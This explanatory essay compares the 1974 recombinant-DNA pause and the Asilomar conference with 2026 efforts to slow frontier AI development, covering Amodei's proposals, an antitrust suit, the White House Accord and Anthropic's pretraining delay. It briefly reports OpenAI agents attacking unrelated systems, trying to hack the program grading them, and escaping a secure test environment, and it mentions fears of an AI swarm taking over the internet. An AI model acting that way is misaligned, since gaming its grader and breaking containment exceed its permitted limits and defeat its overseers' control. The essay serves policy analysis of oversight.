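A year would be very fast for the UN. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat, but they left open whether the rules would be binding. Speed alone would not be enough. Baruch presented his plan for nuclear control ten months after Hiroshima, and it failed because the two main powers disagreed. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Trump told foreign leaders four days before the Barbados summit that he opposed global regulation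 of AI.

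## Two voluntary slowdowns: genetic engineering in 1974 and AI in 2026

Competitors who cannot get governments to set a common rule can try to slow themselves down. Biologists did so in 1974, when they postponed some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies said publicly that they should slow down too.

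### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and multiplied in people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

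The question became urgent in 1973, when Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found an easy way to move genes. They cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, joined a foreign gene to it, and put the ring back into *E. coli*, which copied the gene every time it divided. Other biologists soon asked Cohen for his plasmid.

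In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in the journal *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria genes for toxins or for new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They asked only for caution in experiments with ordinary animal genes. The letter had no legal force, but Berg later recalled that scientists had followed it.

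The scientists gave up fairly little by pausing. The pause did not cover most genetic research, and the scientists who proposed it planned a conference for early 1975 to decide what should follow. It also did not stop anyone from claiming an invention, and Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Some, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, wanted to drop the restrictions. Lawyers at the meeting warned that a technician who fell ill could sue a laboratory for an enormous sum. On the last day, a large majority agreed to resume most of the experiments with precautions that matched the risk, and to keep putting off the most dangerous ones.

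Some of the precautions were physical, such as sealed rooms, and others were biological. At the meeting, Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, promoted the use of bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, spent more than a year developing a strain of *E. coli* that died without nutrients it could hardly find outside the lab.

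The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, and almost everyone who voted was a scientist with a stake in the research. This made agreement easier, but critics have complained ever since that the scientists decided for everyone else.

### Federal guidelines and the race to make insulin

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, published guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed laboratory like those armies had built for biological weapons research. A university that broke the rules could lose its NIH funding, but companies that paid for their own research had no such funding to lose, so the guidelines did not bind them. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 to cover industry too, but none passed, partly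 because many scientists lobbied against them.

By then three groups were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. People with diabetes were using insulin from pigs and cattle, and a human version was likely to have a large market. Walter Gilbert led a group at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman led another at UCSF. The third was Genentech, a company that Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded in 1976. It worked with chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles.

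The guidelines slowed the Harvard group most. Harvard's home city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments for several months while residents debated them. Gilbert's team then needed the highest level of containment to work with the human gene, so in September 1978 it went to a British military laboratory at Porton Down that could provide it. After weeks of work, the researchers found that rat DNA had contaminated their samples and that they had copied the rat insulin gene instead of the human one.

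Genentech could make insulin without the human gene because biochemists already knew the order of the amino acids in its two chains (21 in one and 30 in the other). Chemists at City of Hope built matching DNA from simple chemicals, bacteria made the two chains separately, and the researchers joined them. The guidelines were justifiably much less strict about synthetic DNA. One fear was that human DNA might carry an unknown tumour virus, which could not happen with a short gene that chemists had built.

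Genentech succeeded in August 1978 and licensed its method to the drug company Eli Lilly, which began selling the insulin in 1982. The race continued despite the rules, but the rules gave an advantage to Genentech's safer method, even though they did not bind Genentech.

The best-known breach happened at UCSF in early 1977, when researchers copied the rat insulin gene using a new plasmid, pBR322. An NIH committee had approved the plasmid, but the agency had not yet certified it. The researchers said they destroyed the copies when they learned this. They repeated the work with a certified plasmid and announced their success in May. *Science* reported the breach in September, and senators questioned Rutter and Boyer about it that November.

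The NIH certified pBR322 that summer, so the breach probably endangered nobody. But it shows how competition can lead to breaches of rules that the competitors helped to write. Boyer had signed the 1974 letter, and his laboratory had made the plasmid. Outsiders learned about the breach only months later, from a journalist.

The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the start of 1979 and several times in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed no special approval. At a meeting in 1977, specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily turn into a germ that causes epidemics. Government scientists then put DNA from a mouse virus into the bacteria and fed them to mice, and the mice did not catch the virus. Years of experiments had also caused no known illness. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that commercial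 pressure and fear of foreign competition also mattered. The evidence on safety was good, but competition may explain why officials acted on it so quickly.

### Calls to slow AI

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The letter called for all AI labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who launched an AI company, xAI, that July. No leading developer announced a pause.

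Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them would have revealed little about those dangers. The biologists of 1974 had clearer work to do because they could start breeding weaker bacteria immediately.

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted to slow down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger of AI to humanity.

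Amodei published his essay on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had become much faster since about the start of the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

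He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

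Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought that an extra year or two before the most dangerous abilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. For the third step, he thought a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons would be the easiest to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be much harder. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

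His rivals answered within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and that evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also promised to bring in outside evaluators. He said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

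### The lawsuit and the White House Accord

Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to compete less, and the plaintiffs say that an agreement to improve AI more slowly would make their subscriptions worth less. As evidence they cite the exchange of 12 September and the employees' July letter, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

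The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They will have to prove an agreement, which may be difficult. The executives praised the same essay on the same day, which looks coordinated, but their posts set no speed limit or date.

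Even a weak case could discourage the companies from making a detailed agreement on speed, which would be much stronger evidence against them. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least allow them. If the subscribers are right about the law, a company may not agree with its rivals to slow down together, so it can only slow down alone and lose ground.

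The government's answer came on 29 September, when President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
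- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements or penalties and sets no limit on speed, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Gan's model of the race predicts that the accord will not slow the companies down. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves.

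Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. On the same day OpenAI, a signatory, announced many products meant to make AI more capable and more independent, and the accord did not require it to hold any of them back.

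A company can stop quickly to deal with an immediate problem in its own systems. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. Amodei was asking for a slowdown before anything had gone wrong, which is harder.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the trained numbers that a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one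 another.

As an experiment, Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on more capable models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wants a law that would set this wait at 60 to 90 days for every frontier company and let a government agency lengthen it.

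The AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown, estimated the effects in December. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group uses a computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research, and compares when AI reaches a given ability with and without a delay. The forecasters are very unsure of many of the model's inputs, so they try a wide range of values and report the median result.

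The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods with the models they already have. A simplified calculation, much cruder than the group's model, shows how this works. Suppose the new model would have made research faster by a fraction *g*. Without it for 42 days, researchers fall behind by 42*g* days of work at the old speed. Once they have the new model, they catch up at the higher speed, so the lasting delay in days is

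$$D = \frac{42\,g}{1+g}$$

*D* is 2.4 days if the new model would have made research 6 percent faster, and 8.4 days if it would have made research 25 percent faster. The result also assumes that dangerous abilities depend on research progress. If they depend on finishing this training run, the delay could be closer to the full six weeks. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay.

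The next table compares this with estimates for other measures. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) made their own calculations with the AI Futures Project's model. The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes limiting the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable.

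| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
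| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 15 percent limit on computing for capability research | Very rapid self-improvement | about 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

A 14-day wait can matter more than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping researchers two weeks late, so the next one arrives a little late and then has to wait as well. But the effect is limited, because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime, and it is only slightly worse. Neither wait would provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

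These figures measure only how long each step would postpone danger. Anthropic's main purpose was to improve security and alignment before training a stronger model. If work done in the six weeks prevents a rival from stealing that model, the slowdown will have been useful even if it delays dangerous AI by only three days.

### Objections to companies setting their own pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that the industry should not design its own regulation. In his view, Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was already doing much of the testing it wanted the government to require of others. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. Altman did postpone OpenAI's share sale, saying the company had too much safety work to do, though it was reportedly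 seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside people with the same skills and far higher pay, and might well want to join them. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

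Anthropic invited METR to examine its data and interview its staff. METR reported that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic was calling for a slower pace at the time, so evaluators can evidently publish results that are awkward for the company they examine. But METR was there at Anthropic's invitation and had no power to slow anything down.

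Amodei's November essay answers part of Karpf's criticism. In June he proposed that the government could block dangerous releases, and he now extends this to training. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and that obeying those laws should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz supports these proposals but thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate. He therefore doubts that setting an example to its rivals justifies Anthropic's racing to superintelligence.

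Some critics suspect that the training delay serves Anthropic's interests. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also making sacrifices, such as moving many researchers from capability work to safety. A third thought that an employee would expose the company if the delay were a sham.

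An employee might do so, but it would be better if outsiders did not have to rely on that. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise can have many causes, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss.

Lifland objects that the delay is much too short. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants American companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible while the government seeks an international agreement. If that failed because China was determined to race, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian governments might then build powerful AI first.

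### How the two cases differ

A slowdown should be easier in AI than in biology because there are fewer competitors. By 1974 any well-equipped biology laboratory could join genes, and the pause needed scientists in many countries to cooperate. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and four of their leaders endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But none of those four leads a Chinese developer, whereas foreign biologists largely joined the American pause. Britain's Medical Research Council, for example, told its scientists to observe it.

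Far more money is at stake now. Berg and his colleagues worked mostly for universities, so a scientist who waited seven months might lose a discovery to a rival but wasn't putting a business at risk. Stanford applied for a patent on the method in 1974 that eventually earned about $255 million, but almost nobody was making money from the method at the time. Genentech raised $35 million when it first sold shares to the public in 1980. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026, hundreds of times as much even after adjusting for inflation. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg doubted that a meeting like Asilomar would work as well for newer disputes, partly because so many scientists had gone to work for companies.

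Checking compliance was hard in biology because a forbidden experiment could take place in a flask. The largest AI models need huge data centres, which are difficult to hide, but an outsider cannot tell from the building what the chips inside are doing. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to disclose how they divide their computing power, and independent auditors to verify the figures. In their illustration, a company cuts the share it devotes to capability research from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. It would develop new models more slowly but could sell much more access to its existing ones, so a slowdown in development could speed up adoption.

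OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models score lower, so companies would promise not to go below a certain figure until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but still do badly on a test that used ordinary text. Pachocki acknowledges other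 problems, including that companies' figures are hard to compare and that models also improve after pretraining.

The biologists also had someone to enforce their rules once the first pause was over. The NIH paid for much of their work, so it could punish a university without a new law, although it had no such power over Genentech. AI companies get their money from customers and investors, who often reward speed. The American government could restrain them, as it did in June when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but in September it chose an accord without penalties.
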